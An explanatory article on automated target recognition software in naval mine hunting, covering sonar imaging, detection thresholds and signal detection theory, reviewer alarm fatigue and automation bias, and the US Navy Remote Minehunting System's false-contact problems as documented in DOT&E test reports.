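# Alarm fatigue and misplaced trust in automated target recognition for mine hunting

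## How mines are hunted and where the software comes in

In mine hunting, automated target recognition (ATR) software searches sonar images of the seabed and marks objects that look like mines. Navies use it to pick out places worth a closer look because a sonar survey yields far more imagery than people can search quickly. They usually set it to mark anything suspicious, so most marks fall on rocks, debris or ripples in the sand, and operators have to sort these from the mines. How well they do this depends partly on how much they trust the software. They may dismiss a correct mark after hundreds of wrong ones, or stop checking unmarked areas after a long run of correct marks.

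Moored sea mines float on a cable above an anchor. Bottom mines rest on the seabed, sometimes partly or wholly under the sediment, and explode when their sensors register a ship's magnetic field, noise or pressure. Navies remove mines by sweeping or by hunting. Sweepers tow gear that cuts mooring cables, or equipment that imitates a ship and so sets the mines off. Hunters look for mines one at a time. *Naval Mine Warfare* (2001), a study by the US National Research Council, reports that pressure mines do not respond to magnetic or acoustic sweeping, so they have to be hunted. Mines that nobody finds can badly damage ships, as Iraqi mines did to the US warships Tripoli and Princeton during the 1991 Gulf War, according to the council's earlier study, *Oceanography and Mine Warfare* (2000).

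### One object, four stages

A two-metre cylinder on the bottom of a shipping channel may be a mine or a length of pipe. Mine hunters deal with such objects through detection, classification, identification and neutralisation.

Detection begins when a ship, helicopter or drone carries a sonar over the area. John Femiani, a computer scientist who studies mine detection, wrote in Asia Times in 2026 that such a search produces many "contacts", meaning essentially anything unusual in the sonar data. An operator or a program picks the cylinder out of the background. Picking out too much does little harm at this point, since each extra contact takes a little of somebody's time. But if the cylinder goes unnoticed, nobody will investigate it unless a later pass finds it.

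At classification, an operator or a program judges whether the contact resembles a mine in size and shape. If it does, it is called a mine-like contact, which means that nobody has yet identified it as a mine. A pipe classified as mine-like requires a second visit, but a mine classified as harmless stays in the channel, where ships will sail over it.

Identification settles what the object is, and people normally make this decision. The Avenger-class ships that the National Research Council examined in 2001 sent down a tethered vehicle with a sonar to find the object again and a television camera and floodlights to inspect it. Divers can do the same job. Newer equipment lets the crew stay farther away. Reuters' *How the U.S. Could Clear Mines From the Strait of Hormuz* (2026) describes drones that send data to crews outside the minefield, who identify the object and choose how to deal with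 it. Spendley and Johnston's *Demining Hormuz* reports a US Navy briefing in which an officer said that American doctrine requires visual confirmation by camera, and that this had failed even in the fairly clear water off southern California. A contact that no camera can resolve stays classified as mine-like, and somebody has to decide whether to destroy it, avoid it or go back. If the crew mistakes a mine for a pipe, there is no later stage to catch the error.

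Neutralisation usually means placing an explosive charge beside the mine. One device that does this is the Archerfish, a remotely operated vehicle about two metres long that sends video back along a cable and destroys itself with its target. Reuters puts its price at tens of thousands of dollars, so a crew that mistakes a pipe for a mine and blows it up wastes roughly that much. Commanders may also leave contacts alone because they lie outside the route ships need. *Multi-phase performance evaluation for modern minehunting systems* handles this case by dividing the area into small map cells and computing the probability that a mine remains in each. A hunt therefore ends with an estimate of the remaining risk, which depends on every earlier judgement about whether a contact was a mine.

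Early errors also take more work to correct at each later stage. A rock can be marked as a possible mine in seconds, but if nobody rejects the mark, a vehicle or a diver has to inspect it. The National Research Council warned in a 2001 study that too many mine-like objects on the bottom can make hunting so slow that a navy may have to sweep instead. An enemy can cause this deliberately. The council pointed out in a 2000 study that empty barrels among a few real mines are enough, because hunters must find and classify each barrel too.

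### Sonar images and why they pile up

Side-scan sonar sends pulses of sound out to the sides of a moving vehicle or towed body. The beam is narrow along the track and wide vertically, about 1 degree by 40 in the typical system Esther Dura describes in a review of side-scan image processing. Each pulse therefore returns echoes from one thin strip of seabed. A processor turns the strength of the echoes, in order of arrival, into a row of grey pixels, and the rows build up into an image as the sonar moves forward. An object that rises above the seabed reflects sound strongly and blocks it from reaching the ground behind, so it appears as a bright highlight with a dark shadow stretching away from the sonar. Synthetic aperture sonar gives finer detail by combining the echoes of many successive pulses, as though one much longer receiver had collected them.

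Boulders and oil drums also have a highlight and a shadow, and a hollow in the seabed can cast a shadow with no object there. A mine's appearance varies too, because the strength of its echo depends on the angle at which the sound strikes it. McKay, Monga and Raj (2017) report in *Robust Sonar ATR Through Bayesian Pose Corrected Sparse Classification* that sand patterns, rocks and debris confuse detection programs and cause many false alarms. Better sensors help only up to a point, because greater detail comes with less coverage. Side-scan and synthetic aperture sonars cover the seabed quickly. Forward-looking sonars and cameras show more detail but cover little area, so navies keep them for the later stages, as *Automatic target recognition for mine countermeasure missions* explains.

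Operators review much of the imagery only after the vehicle returns, a step called post-mission analysis. Radio hardly penetrates seawater, and sound carries data too slowly for a submerged drone to transmit everything it records. Aircraft have had a similar problem. In 2001 the US Navy's MH-53E helicopters had no data link beyond the line of sight, and the National Research Council found that their crews' sonar contacts went largely to post-mission analysis. This leaves a few operators with hours of recordings to review at once. The delay can also hide equipment faults. On several hunts described in the briefing that Spendley and Johnston obtained, the sonar had failed to record, and crews discovered this only when they began to analyse the data.

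### What the software does

The early argument for automation was that people do this work badly under pressure. *Method and apparatus for automatically identifying targets in sonar images*, an early US patent, states that analysts make frequent errors and omissions when they review massive amounts of sonar data in short periods.

Dura describes the two steps that many programs follow. The first finds regions that might hold a mine. A common method slides a template, a bright patch followed by a dark one, across the image and keeps the positions where the pixels match it well enough. The second step measures features of each region, such as the shape of the shadow, and sorts the regions into mine-like and not mine-like. Together, the steps cover what mine hunters call detection and classification. Newer programs learn from example images instead of following a hand-made template. They often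 perform better, but Femiani cautions that they need representative examples and that sonar images are expensive to collect and label. Stone (2026), in *US Navy turns to AI firm Domino*, reported a US Navy contract worth up to $99.7 million for Project AMMO, which aims to improve underwater mine detection with machine learning. The contractor says it has cut the time needed to update a model for unfamiliar mines from as much as six months to days.

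The software usually gives the operator simple output. In *The Effect of Informing Participants of the Response Bias* (Knocton, Hunter and colleagues, 2021), a Canadian study of people searching for mines with software help, a rectangle marked each suspicious part of the image. Commercial products may add a score. In Unmanned Systems Technology's *Automatic Target Recognition (ATR) System*, one maker promises operators a measure of how "mine-like" each potential target is.

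The threshold is the score above which the software flags an object. A flag on a real mine is a hit, a flag on anything else is a false alarm, and a real mine without a flag is a miss. For example, a program that scores objects from 0 to 1 might give 0.9 to a mine lying in the open, 0.4 to a mine half under the sand, and between 0.3 and 0.6 to forty nearby boulders. With the threshold at 0.8, the software flags the mine in the open and misses the half-buried one. With the threshold below 0.3, it flags both mines and all forty boulders. Moving the threshold only trades one kind of error for the other, and engineers plot this trade-off as a receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve.

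Navies generally choose a low, or liberal, threshold because a missed mine can sink a ship, while a false alarm takes only some of an operator's time. Knocton and colleagues call this the typical setting, but they add that the parameters of operational systems are not publicly releasable, so outsiders cannot check how low a given navy sets its threshold. The reasoning is sound if the operator examines the five-hundredth box as carefully as the first. But if reviewing so many boxes makes the operator less careful, a lower threshold can result in more real mines being flagged and still leave more of them in the water, because the operator rejects correct flags.

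### Filter and cue

How much of the material the operator sees matters as much as the software's threshold. The software can serve as a filter, where the operator sees only what it flagged, or as a cue, where the operator sees all the material with the flags marked on it.

Bedrock, an American seabed survey company, uses its software much like a filter, according to a company press release in Seapower Magazine, *Bedrock Ocean Exploration Launches Onboard Automated Target Recognition with Real-Time Human Review* (2026). The software runs on board the underwater vehicle at the end of each survey line. When the vehicle surfaces, it sends ashore the position and sonar image of each contact for experts to accept, reject or annotate. The company says this typically takes less than five minutes, compared with days to months for the usual cycle of recovering, processing and reviewing the data. Bridgit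 Boulahanis, Bedrock's head of data, says the human review is needed because "a list of coordinates from an algorithm isn't a true contact". An expert who looks only at those contacts can remove false alarms but cannot notice a mine the software failed to flag. The company also sends summary snapshots of the sonar data, which reduce this problem but don't eliminate it.

In the experiment by Knocton and colleagues, the rectangles were cues. Participants saw the whole image and could click on a mine anywhere in it, including outside the rectangles. A reviewer working this way can catch a mine the software missed, but only by searching the whole image, which uses up much of the time the software was supposed to save. Reviewers are tempted to search the rectangles and only glance at the rest. A reviewer who does this is using the cues as a filter, even though nobody chose that, and commanders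 may go on believing that a person searched the whole seabed.

Operators and algorithms can also divide the work in other ways. Williams, Couillard and Dugelay (2014), in *On human perception and automatic target recognition*, tried several on images from a real mine-search exercise and measured performance against the amount of human effort. *Human in the loop for autonomous underwater threat recognition* describes dividing the images between operators and algorithms by terrain, using a map of how difficult each part of the seabed is.

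### Trust and its failures

Researchers use the term compliance for acting on an automated aid when it flags something, as when an analyst sends a vehicle to inspect an object the software has boxed. Reliance is assuming that all is well when the aid flags nothing, as when the analyst scrolls past a stretch of seabed because it has no boxes. Either can be right or wrong, depending on whether the software is correct. An operator may also do one often and the other rarely.

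Alarm fatigue is a slower, weaker or absent response to alarms after long exposure to many of them. An analyst who spent twenty seconds on each box at the start of post-mission analysis, but spends two by the sixth hour, has alarm fatigue. The cry-wolf effect is caused specifically by false alarms, which lead the operator to discount later ones. If the software has flagged fifty objects in a boulder field and all were boulders, the analyst might reject the fifty-first almost on sight, even though it is a mine. That analyst may be fresh and alert, and would still examine a box on open sand with care. A rest break might therefore help with alarm fatigue but would do little to reduce the cry-wolf effect.

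Knocton and colleagues, reviewing earlier research, link the strength of the cry-wolf effect to positive predictive value, the share of flags that are real targets. As that share falls, people comply with the flags less. An analyst who knows that one box in a hundred holds a mine is right to doubt each box, as long as they still examine it.

Automation bias is the opposite tendency, to follow an automated aid instead of checking the evidence oneself. An analyst shows this bias by reporting a rock as mine-like because the software scored it at 0.95, even though its shadow has the wrong shape. An analyst also shows it by noticing a faint mine-like shadow but dismissing it because the software did not mark it.

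Operators may therefore trust ATR too little and ignore its correct flags, or trust it too much and accept both its false alarms and its failures to flag mines. Every false alarm appears on the screen, where the operator has to deal with it, while a miss leaves nothing to see. Knocton and colleagues cite research finding that false alarms do more damage than misses because people notice them more. An operator may thus grow irritated by frequent false alarms without knowing how often the software misses mines.

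ATR software can miss many objects. In work published in 2013, a method from the Canadian defence laboratory DRDC Atlantic detected only 39% of the mine-like objects in an unfamiliar set of sonar images. The laboratory later obtained the correct answers, found that one constraint on a filter had caused much of the trouble, and greatly improved the results by removing it. The software is old, so the figure is weak evidence about current programs. But the laboratory found the fault only because there was a list of what was really on the seabed. Until then, an operator who trusted that unmarked images were clear would have missed about six in ten of the objects.

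## How the detection threshold sets the reviewers' workload

A navy can miss fewer mines by lowering its software's detection threshold, but its operators then have more flags to review. Signal detection theory can be used to calculate how many more. Engineers developed the theory in the 1950s for electronic signals, and psychologists adopted it to study how people notice faint sights and sounds. David Green and John Swets wrote a standard textbook on it in 1966. *Psychological Science Can Improve Diagnostic Decisions* (Swets, Dawes and Monahan, 2000) applied it to yes-or-no decisions, from diagnosing cancer to finding cracks in aircraft wings.

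### Two overlapping sets of scores

The theory assumes that all the evidence about an object can be reduced to one number. Mine-hunting software produces such a number when it scores a contact. Mines tend to score higher than clutter such as rocks, but a graph of how often each score occurs has two overlapping humps, one for clutter and one for mines. An object whose score falls in the overlap could be either, so some errors are unavoidable.

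In the standard version, which Landy, in *Signal Detection Theory*, sets out, both humps are bell curves of the same width. Sensitivity, written d′, is the distance between their peaks, measured in standard deviations:

d′ = (mean score of mines − mean score of clutter) / standard deviation

The humps coincide when d′ is 0, so the software does no better than chance, and they hardly overlap when d′ is 4. The sonar, the seabed and the quality of the software determine d′, and moving the threshold does not change it.

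The threshold is a vertical line through the graph. The hit rate is the share of the mine hump to the right of the line, and the false alarm rate is the share of the clutter hump to the right of it. Moving the line left raises both rates. The ROC curve plots the resulting pairs of rates, and a program with a larger d′ has a higher curve. Swets and colleagues point out that without the curve, nobody can tell whether two pairs of rates reflect different accuracy or only different thresholds. A maker who advertises a 95% hit rate may have a better program than a rival who advertises 80%, or just a lower threshold.

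### An invented survey

Suppose a survey area contains 10 mines and 5,000 mine-sized pieces of clutter, the software has a d′ of 2.5, and a reviewer needs one minute for each flag. These numbers are illustrative. The thresholds in the table are in standard deviations above the average clutter score.

| Threshold | Hit rate | False alarm rate | Flags | PPV | Review time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
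| 0.5 | 97.7% | 30.9% | about 1,550 | 0.6% | 26 hours |
| 1.5 | 84.1% | 6.7% | about 342 | 2.5% | 5.7 hours |
| 2.5 | 50% | 0.6% | about 36 | 14% | 36 minutes |

The lower the threshold, the more flags reviewers must check to find each additional mine. Lowering it from 2.5 to 1.5 finds between three and four more mines, with about 90 extra flags for each one. Lowering it again to 0.5 finds between one and two more, with about 890 extra flags for each one.

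The PPV is low even at the strictest setting because mines are so rare. Cazares (2017), in *The Threat Detection System That Cried Wolf*, describes this as a difference between the developer's view of a system and the operator's. Her example is an imaginary cargo scanner that catches 90 of 100 bombs and gives false alarms on 500 of 10,000 harmless items. The developer is pleased with the 90% hit rate and 5% false alarm rate, but the operator sees 590 alarms, of which 500 are false.

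Because mines are rare, the lack of an alarm also seems more reassuring than it should. Cazares counts how often an item without an alarm is harmless, and for her scanner it almost always is. But in the mine survey, the strictest threshold leaves half the mines unflagged, and 99.9% of the unflagged objects are still harmless. If the program flagged nothing, 99.8% would be harmless. An operator who checked a hundred unflagged objects and found only rocks would learn almost nothing about how many mines the software misses.

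Real scores may not follow bell curves. The highest clutter scores matter most, since a few kinds of debris may look very much like mines. If 2% of the clutter scored above the strictest threshold, instead of the 0.6% the bell curve predicts, the reviewer would examine about 105 flags instead of 36.

### Why mine hunters count false alarms by area

Each false alarm rate in the table is the number of false alarms divided by the 5,000 pieces of clutter, but nobody knows how many pieces a real seabed holds. Cazares gives the example of a system that searches a road for buried bombs. Testers can count the bombs it finds and its false alarms, but they cannot say how many times it correctly raised no alarm over empty road. They could count once per metre or once per centimetre, and the false alarm rate would depend on that arbitrary choice.

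Testers on land can avoid part of the problem by digging. Cazares and Bartel's *Receiver-Operating Characteristic (ROC) Curves to Assess Advanced Detection and Classification Technology* describes trials of systems for finding unexploded munitions, in which teams excavated every object detected at the site. In one trial, the system correctly classified all the munitions with 234 false alarms. Digging up everything it detected would have produced almost 600. Under water, such checks are expensive and put divers at risk, and the trials are small. One had nine munitions and six pieces of clutter, all placed for the test. Even a system that found all nine could have a true hit rate as low as 66%, by the method Cazares and Bartel use for their error bars on land.

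Bartel and Cazares (2021), in *Metrics for Assessing Underwater Demonstrations for Detection and Classification of Unexploded Ordnance*, list four ways of estimating the false alarm rate in these trials. The simplest is to divide the number of false alarms by the number of clutter objects that the divers put down. But the seabed also has natural rocks and existing rubbish, so a system with twelve false alarms and six planted objects would have a rate of 200%. A more widely used version divides by the number of objects the system detected, after subtracting the planted munitions. This measures how well the system discards the harmless objects it detects. A program that detects 1,000 harmless objects and discards 810 of them has the same 19% rate as one that detects 100 and discards 81, although it leaves the operator ten times as many false alarms.

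Dividing the number of false alarms by the area searched avoids these problems. If the invented survey covered 50 square kilometres, its three thresholds would give about 31, 7 and 0.6 false alarms per square kilometre. A planner can multiply this density by the area to be searched and the minutes per flag to get the review time. False classification density, which became a practical concern with the US Navy's Remote Minehunting System, is one such measure. However, it depends on the seabed. The same software at the same threshold will flag more on a rocky bottom than on smooth sand, so a density from one place is a poor forecast for another.

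### A near-perfect curve and a long queue

Engineers often sum up an ROC curve by the area under it, which is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect separation. Swets and colleagues explain this area as the probability that a randomly chosen target has a higher score than a randomly chosen non-target.

The area for the invented software is high, at 0.96, but there are 5,000 pieces of clutter, so on average about 190 of them score higher than any given mine. The lowest-scoring of the ten mines would typically have some 840 above it. Real sonar software has the same problem. The 2019 paper *Evaluation of image features for discriminating targets from false positives* reports that existing detectors for synthetic aperture sonar can be nearly perfect in accuracy and still often produce a high ratio of false positives.

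Lekhak, Pulakurthi and Ientilucci (2026) measured the gap on land in *Human-in-the-Loop Signature Bootstrapping for UAV Hyperspectral PFM-1 Mine Detection*. Their drone image recorded 272 wavelengths at every pixel and covered a site with seven PFM-1 mines, each about 12 centimetres long. Only 248 of the image's 5.9 million pixels belonged to mines. Three detection programs ended with areas under the curve between 0.995 and 0.999, but their average precision was only 0.15 to 0.31. Average precision is roughly the PPV averaged over the points in the ranking where each mine pixel appears.

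Lekhak and colleagues counted how many places a person would have to inspect to find all seven mines. Each program proposed six places at a time. A simulated operator checked them against the correct answers, and the program used any confirmed mines to refine its template for the next round. Three programs needed 9, 22 and 38 inspections. Two versions of a fourth program needed 2,897 and 4,558, although one version had found five mines within its first nine inspections.

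A short trial would have given the wrong impression of these programs. Among their first six proposals, both slow versions found at least two mines, while the programs that needed 22 and 38 inspections found none. Lekhak and colleagues recommend that researchers report the number of candidates reviewed, along with a curve of mines found against cumulative false alarms. The experiment covers only one scene, and its simulated operator never makes a mistake or gets tired, so it measures how many candidates need review but not how well a person would review them.

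Another remedy is to measure only the area under the part of the curve where the number of false alarms is tolerable. *A large comparison of feature-based approaches for buried target classification* (2017), a study of ground-penetrating radar, measures it up to 0.02 false alarms per square metre, or one in every 50 square metres. That limit may suit a lane of ground in front of a vehicle, but on the seabed it would allow 20,000 false alarms per square kilometre, so mine hunters would need a far stricter one.

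### The reviewer as a second stage

In a filter arrangement, the navy finds a mine only if the software flags it and the reviewer then accepts the flag. The share of mines found is therefore:

machine hit rate × reviewer hit rate on flagged mines

*Combining Model Based and In Situ Performance Prediction*, by Gazagnaire, Beaujean and Stack, defines percent clearance as the share of mines found. Under its formula, that share can never exceed the software's hit rate, however good the reviewer is.

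A second stage can be worthwhile. Cazares adds a better and more expensive scanner to her cargo example, and passes it only the 590 items that set off the first. It catches 88 of the 90 bombs among them and raises 20 false alarms. The overall hit rate falls from 90% to 88%, while the PPV rises from 15% to 81%. The example treats the second scanner's performance as fixed, but a person who has to examine hundreds of rocks may perform worse as the queue grows.

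Suppose the reviewer in the invented survey accepts 95% of the flagged mines at every threshold. The lowest threshold then finds 93% of all the mines, the middle one 80% and the strictest 48%. If 26 hours of almost entirely false flags reduce that rate to 80% at the lowest threshold, while the shorter queues leave it at 95%, the lowest threshold finds only 78% of the mines (0.977 × 0.80). It then takes 20 more hours of review than the middle threshold and finds slightly fewer mines.

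The break-even point is the reviewer hit rate, r, at which the two thresholds find equally many:

0.977 × r = 0.841 × 0.95, so r ≈ 0.82

The middle threshold is better if the long queue lowers the reviewer's hit rate by more than about 13 percentage points. The drop to 80% is only an assumption, and experiments and records of actual searches are needed to find out whether real reviewers get that much worse. The same calculation gives little support for very strict thresholds, because the strictest setting would beat the lowest only if the reviewer's hit rate on the long queue fell below 49%.

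Sometimes the second stage fails altogether. Cazares cites a 1987 New York Times report that someone on an American warship off Bahrain had turned off an audible radar alarm because its frequent beeps bothered him. The radar operator was looking away when the system flashed a warning of an approaching Iraqi jet, and the jet's attack killed 37 sailors.

A cue arrangement adds a second term to the formula, for mines that the reviewer finds without a flag:

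(machine hit rate × reviewer hit rate on flagged mines) + (machine miss rate × reviewer hit rate on unflagged mines)

At the middle threshold, a reviewer who finds half of the unflagged mines raises the total share of mines found from 80% to 88%, but one who only glances at the unmarked seabed adds almost nothing.

### Weighing a miss against a false alarm

If the reviewer's performance did not depend on the queue, there would be a simple rule for choosing the threshold. Swets and colleagues credit it to Peterson, Birdsall and Fox, who derived it in 1954. It uses the likelihood ratio, which is the height of the mine hump at a given score divided by the height of the clutter hump. A ratio of 2 means that a mine is twice as likely as a piece of clutter to get that score. With p for prevalence, the best threshold is the score at which

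likelihood ratio = ((1 − p) / p) × (cost of a false alarm / cost of a miss)

The full formula also counts the benefits of correct decisions, which this version sets to zero. The first factor makes the threshold stricter when targets are rare, and the second makes it more lenient when misses are more harmful. Mine hunters face both pressures at once, like the airport baggage screeners Landy describes, for whom bombs are rare but missing one could be disastrous.

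In the invented survey there are 500 pieces of clutter for every mine, so the first factor is 500. If a miss were no worse than a false alarm, the best threshold would be 3.7 standard deviations above the clutter mean, and the software would flag about one of the ten mines. A neutral threshold, midway between the two humps, has a likelihood ratio of 1, so it is best only if a miss is 500 times as bad as a false alarm. The middle threshold in the table is best if a miss is about 270 times as bad, and the lowest is best if it is about 3,300 times as bad.

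The real ratio between the cost of a missed mine and the cost of a false alarm is hard to say. McKay, Raj and colleagues (2016), in *Discriminative Sparsity for Sonar ATR*, name the two costs as a mine left undisturbed and expensive measures against a harmless object. But most false alarms don't lead to those measures. A rock that the reviewer rejects after a minute costs a minute's pay, and one that gets past the reviewer may also cost an Archerfish.

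If a false alarm costs a minute's pay, a mine that sinks a ship might easily cost a million times as much. The best threshold would then be 1.8 standard deviations below the clutter mean. At that threshold, the software would flag about 96% of the clutter and the review would take 80 hours, so the navy would hardly need the software.

### What the rule leaves out

The rule gives this odd result because it treats every flag separately. The fifteen-hundredth false alarm counts the same as the first, and the rule makes no allowance for reviewers running out of time or becoming less careful as flags accumulate.

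Suppose instead that the reviewer has six hours, enough for 360 flags. At the middle threshold, the reviewer can check the whole queue and, with a 95% hit rate, finds about eight mines. At the lowest threshold, the reviewer gets through less than a quarter of the queue. If the flags appear in the order the vehicle passed over the objects, the reviewer finds about two mines, because false alarms take up the time needed to check the rest.

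Sorting the flags by score largely solves this problem, because the reviewer then sees almost the same 360 objects at either threshold and finds about eight mines each time. Sorting does not stop a reviewer from changing how they judge each flag.

Some change in the reviewers' criterion is reasonable. Before the software has scored anything, the odds that an object in the survey is a mine are 1 to 500. A flag at the strictest threshold raises them to about 1 to 6, but a flag at the lowest raises them only to about 1 to 158. A sensible reviewer should want clearer evidence in the image before accepting a flag at the lowest threshold, and will therefore reject more real mines even when fully alert. Showing the score beside each flag would help reviewers distinguish objects that barely passed the threshold from those that passed it easily. Landy adds that people seem to be bad at choosing a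 suitable criterion when targets are very rare, so their adjustment may be far from ideal.

Sorkin and Woods (1985), in *Systems with Human Monitors*, analysed the automated monitor and the person it alerts as one detection system. They had in mind factories, cockpits and power plant control rooms, but the approach also fits mine hunting. The threshold that is best for the software alone may be wrong for the pair, as the reviewer's drop from 95% to 80% illustrated.

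Later models describe how the person uses the aid's advice. In one, the contingent cutoff model, the operator needs less evidence to call an object a mine when the aid has marked it, and more when it has not. At the middle threshold in the invented survey, the odds against a mine are about 40 to 1 for a marked object and 2,900 to 1 for an unmarked one, so an ideal operator would require much more evidence for the unmarked object. *Identifying Inefficient Strategies in Automation-Aided Signal Detection* (2022) summarises earlier research suggesting that people adjust in the right direction, but by too little. An operator who adjusts too little rejects too many marked mines and sends too many unmarked rocks for inspection.

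These odds assume that the reviewer's evidence is independent of the software's, but in mine hunting both usually depend on the same sonar image. A boulder with a mine-like shadow can fool both, and both can miss a mine that is mostly under the sand. A reviewer's record on ordinary seabed is therefore a poor guide to how well they will reject rocks that have fooled the software. To estimate that, testers have to measure the reviewer's performance on objects the software has flagged.

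## The US Navy's Remote Minehunting System and its false contacts

The US Navy started its Remote Minehunting System in 1993 and cancelled it after a failed evaluation in 2015. Testers had complained about its false contacts since at least 2006 in the public annual reports of the Pentagon's Director of Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E). This office is independent of the armed services and judges whether new equipment works in the conditions that crews will meet. Its reports also cover the effects of false contacts after review, when they use up search time and neutralisers.

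The system consisted of an unmanned diesel vehicle that ran partly submerged and towed a sonar, the AN/AQS-20A. Its mother ship was a Littoral Combat Ship, a small warship meant to stay outside the minefield. According to DOT&E's report for fiscal year 2015, the vehicle recorded its sonar data on a removable hard drive. After recovering the vehicle, operators moved the data to a workstation for post-mission analysis and marked the contacts that looked like mines. A false contact in these reports therefore results from the sonar, its processing equipment and a sailor's judgement together. DOT&E published no separate scores for them, so the case is evidence about the whole chain and not about ATR software alone.

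### A requirement with no upper limit

In August 2006, sailors from the fleet tried out the system aboard a substitute vessel. DOT&E's *AN/WLD-1(V)1 Remote Mine-hunting System (RMS)*, the office's report for that fiscal year, describes a high false classification density, defined as the number of objects wrongly classified as mine-like per square mile. The Navy's requirements document set no maximum for this density, so the system could meet its requirements no matter how many objects were wrongly classified.

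DOT&E worried that a commander might avoid an area unnecessarily because it seemed to be full of mines. Counting review hours doesn't capture this effect. A commander who reroutes ships around a field of boulders has accepted many false contacts at once, and the mistake may never be discovered because no ship goes there.

The requirements were also vague because they specified a search speed and a level of confidence that the search had found all the expected mines, but not the conditions under which testers should measure them. A slower search can be more thorough, so increasing the speed can reduce confidence. DOT&E noted that the design of a test can influence both.

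The 2006 trial also could not show how well the sonar worked, because the testers' records of where they had placed some of the dummy mines on the seabed were suspect. If the records put a dummy 200 metres from its true position and the operators mark it correctly, the scorer finds a contact with no mine under it and a mine with no contact, and counts both a false alarm and a miss. A few such errors can make a good sonar look bad. A wrongly recorded position can also inflate a poor sonar's score if the operators mark a rock that happens to lie there. DOT&E asked the Navy to determine the positions of the dummies and other objects before future tests, to check them again afterwards, and to set limits for false classification density. In September 2006, the month after the trial, the Navy approved the purchase of four more systems.

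### Limits set and exceeded

DOT&E's report for fiscal year 2013, its first on the programme since 2008, found that false classification density exceeded the Navy's limits in two of the sonar's three search modes. A helicopter towed the sonar, the AN/AQS-20A, in these tests, so the unmanned vehicle did not cause the excess. DOT&E didn't publish the limits, the measured densities or the names of the two modes, so outsiders cannot tell how far the sonar exceeded the limits.

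In 2013 DOT&E defined the measure of false classifications as the number of "non-mine like objects" wrongly classified as mine-like. Read literally, this leaves out an oil drum that resembles a mine, because the operator who called it mine-like was right. A sonar could therefore stay within its limit for false classifications and still give the crew a long list of harmless objects to visit.

In the same tests, errors in the estimated depth of contacts exceeded the Navy's limits in every mode. Depth matters most for moored mines. Poor depth estimates make false contacts harder to dismiss safely, because a crew that sends a vehicle to the reported depth and finds nothing there has to decide whether the contact was false or the mine is a few metres higher up.

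To identify bottom objects in shallow water, the crew could fit the sonar body with an electro-optical device that took detailed images. In 2008 tests, the system had trouble finding bottom objects again in deeper water. In a 2012 assessment, operators had difficulty identifying bottom objects in murky water like that expected on real operations. Every false contact that got past the reviewers was another object to find again and identify.

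### Pruning contacts with repeated passes

Requiring stronger evidence before calling a contact mine-like would have made the AN/AQS-20A miss more mines, and it was already missing too many. In 2015 DOT&E reported that the sonar, searching in a single pass, had not yet met its detection and classification requirements against several kinds of mine, including stealthy mines on the bottom and mines moored near the bottom in deep water.

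The Navy instead searched the same area several times. Software compared contacts from each pass to "prune out" most of the false ones before the crew sent anything to identify or destroy contacts. Under the Navy's tactics, sailors were to plan extra sorties to check whether each contact in the water column was persistent, meaning that it was still there on a later pass. They handed persistent contacts to another system for identification and neutralisation.

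DOT&E gave no details of the rule for dropping a contact, but a hypothetical example shows how such rules work. Suppose a mine and a boulder shaped like a mine each have a 90% chance of producing a mine-like contact on each pass. A patch of changeable clutter, such as a shoal of fish or a ripple that looks solid from one angle, has a 30% chance. If the passes are independent, the share of each that stays on the list is as follows.

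| Rule for keeping a contact | Mines | Changeable clutter | Mine-shaped boulders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seen on a single pass | 90% | 30% | 90% |
| Seen on both of two passes | 81% | 9% | 81% |
| Seen on at least two of three passes | 97% | 22% | 97% |

Requiring a contact to appear on both of two passes removes most of the clutter that changes between passes, but also loses some mines. A third pass recovers those mines but adds clutter and takes more time. Such rules can't separate the boulders from the mines, because the boulders are real objects that look much the same on each pass. The software will usually discard a stealthy mine as clutter if it shows up on only one pass in three. DOT&E's public account gives no figure for real mines lost this way.

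The Navy showed that pruning brought false classification density down to its acceptable limits under some conditions. But in tests aboard the USS Independence in late 2014, the new procedures did not appreciably reduce the density in all the conditions that mattered for operations. DOT&E did not say in which conditions they failed. Persistent clutter is one plausible cause. Another is error in the reported positions, since the software can compare two contacts only if it can tell that they belong to the same object.

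Even where pruning worked, the extra passes slowed the search. The Navy had expected one pass to be enough when it predicted the sustained area coverage rate, which is how much area a ship can search over a long operation. If every stretch of seabed needs three passes, the vehicle covers a third as much new ground per hour of searching. DOT&E concluded that the continuing need for extra passes would prevent the ship and its equipment from reaching the predicted rates.

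*Application of Model-Based Systems Engineering (MBSE) to compare legacy and future forces* (Frank, 2014), a student team project at the US Naval Postgraduate School, shows how much those predictions depended on steady searching. In the team's simulation, the Remote Minehunting System could outdo the older ships and helicopters in sustained coverage if it kept searching at 10 knots, cut the time to deploy and recover its gear to 15 minutes, and stayed out for 24 hours at a time. A vehicle that met all three targets would still lose most of that advantage if it had to search everything three times.

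In 2013 the Navy was already considering repeated passes with the sonar at different depths, because one pass did not cover the whole water column. These extra passes are for finding mines that the first pass could not have detected, whereas pruning passes are for checking the contacts it produced. A planner who needs both has to multiply the number of depths by the number of passes at each depth, so two depths with three passes each require six passes.

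Pruning also helps the analysts less than the crews who later visit the contacts. The software worked on contacts that analysts had already marked, and each pass gave them another recording to review. The Navy therefore reduced wasted visits by giving analysts more imagery, most of it of seabed they had already seen. Analysts who know that software will later drop isolated contacts may also mark doubtful objects more freely or look less closely on the second pass. DOT&E's reports contain no measurements of either effect.

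### Several contacts on one mine

From April to August 2015, the Navy ran a technical evaluation of the whole set of mine-hunting equipment aboard the Independence. Preliminary results in DOT&E's report for that year revealed an error that false classification density does not count. Operators sometimes made several mine-like calls on a single mine. DOT&E considered this normal, since a sonar that passes a mine several times in good conditions should detect it several times. A program called the contact management tool was supposed to compare the positions of the calls and list each object once.

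In multiple cases, the tool let through more than one contact for the same mine. The ship then assigned the extra contacts to the Airborne Mine Neutralization System, a helicopter-borne launcher that lowers small remotely operated neutralisers into the water. In most of these cases, the crew made further attack runs on a mine it had already identified and neutralised. The neutralisers in the evaluation were inert, so a crew returning to the spot would have found the target intact. With live charges, the crew might have found only debris on the second visit, but the visit would still have used helicopter time and perhaps another neutraliser.

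A tool of this kind needs a threshold distance below which it merges two contacts into one. Suppose the threshold is 20 metres and the sonar's positions can be wrong by 15 metres. Two contacts from the same mine may then be recorded up to 30 metres apart and remain separate, which wastes the crew's effort. Raising the threshold to 30 metres removes these duplicates, but it also merges two real mines 25 metres apart into a single entry. The crew can then destroy one mine, cross the entry off and leave the other in the channel.

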